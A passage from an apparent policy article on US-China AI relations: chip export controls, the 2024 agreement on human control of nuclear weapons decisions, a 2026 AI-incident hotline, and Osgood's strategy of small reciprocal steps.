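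Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of AI chips while it seeks China's cooperation. The controls may preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without being overtaken. But if China agreed to match the slowdown, it would give up progress while still short of chips, so its government might see the offer as a way to keep China behind.

The United States and China have made some small matching commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement probably didn't stop either side from doing anything it wanted to do. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

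In Osgood's scheme, small steps like these are useful because they can lead to larger ones. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow either country's AI program or let one side inspect the other's. An American official who received a warning from Beijing that a new kind of model was dangerous would still have to judge whether the warning was true or an attempt to slow the United States down.
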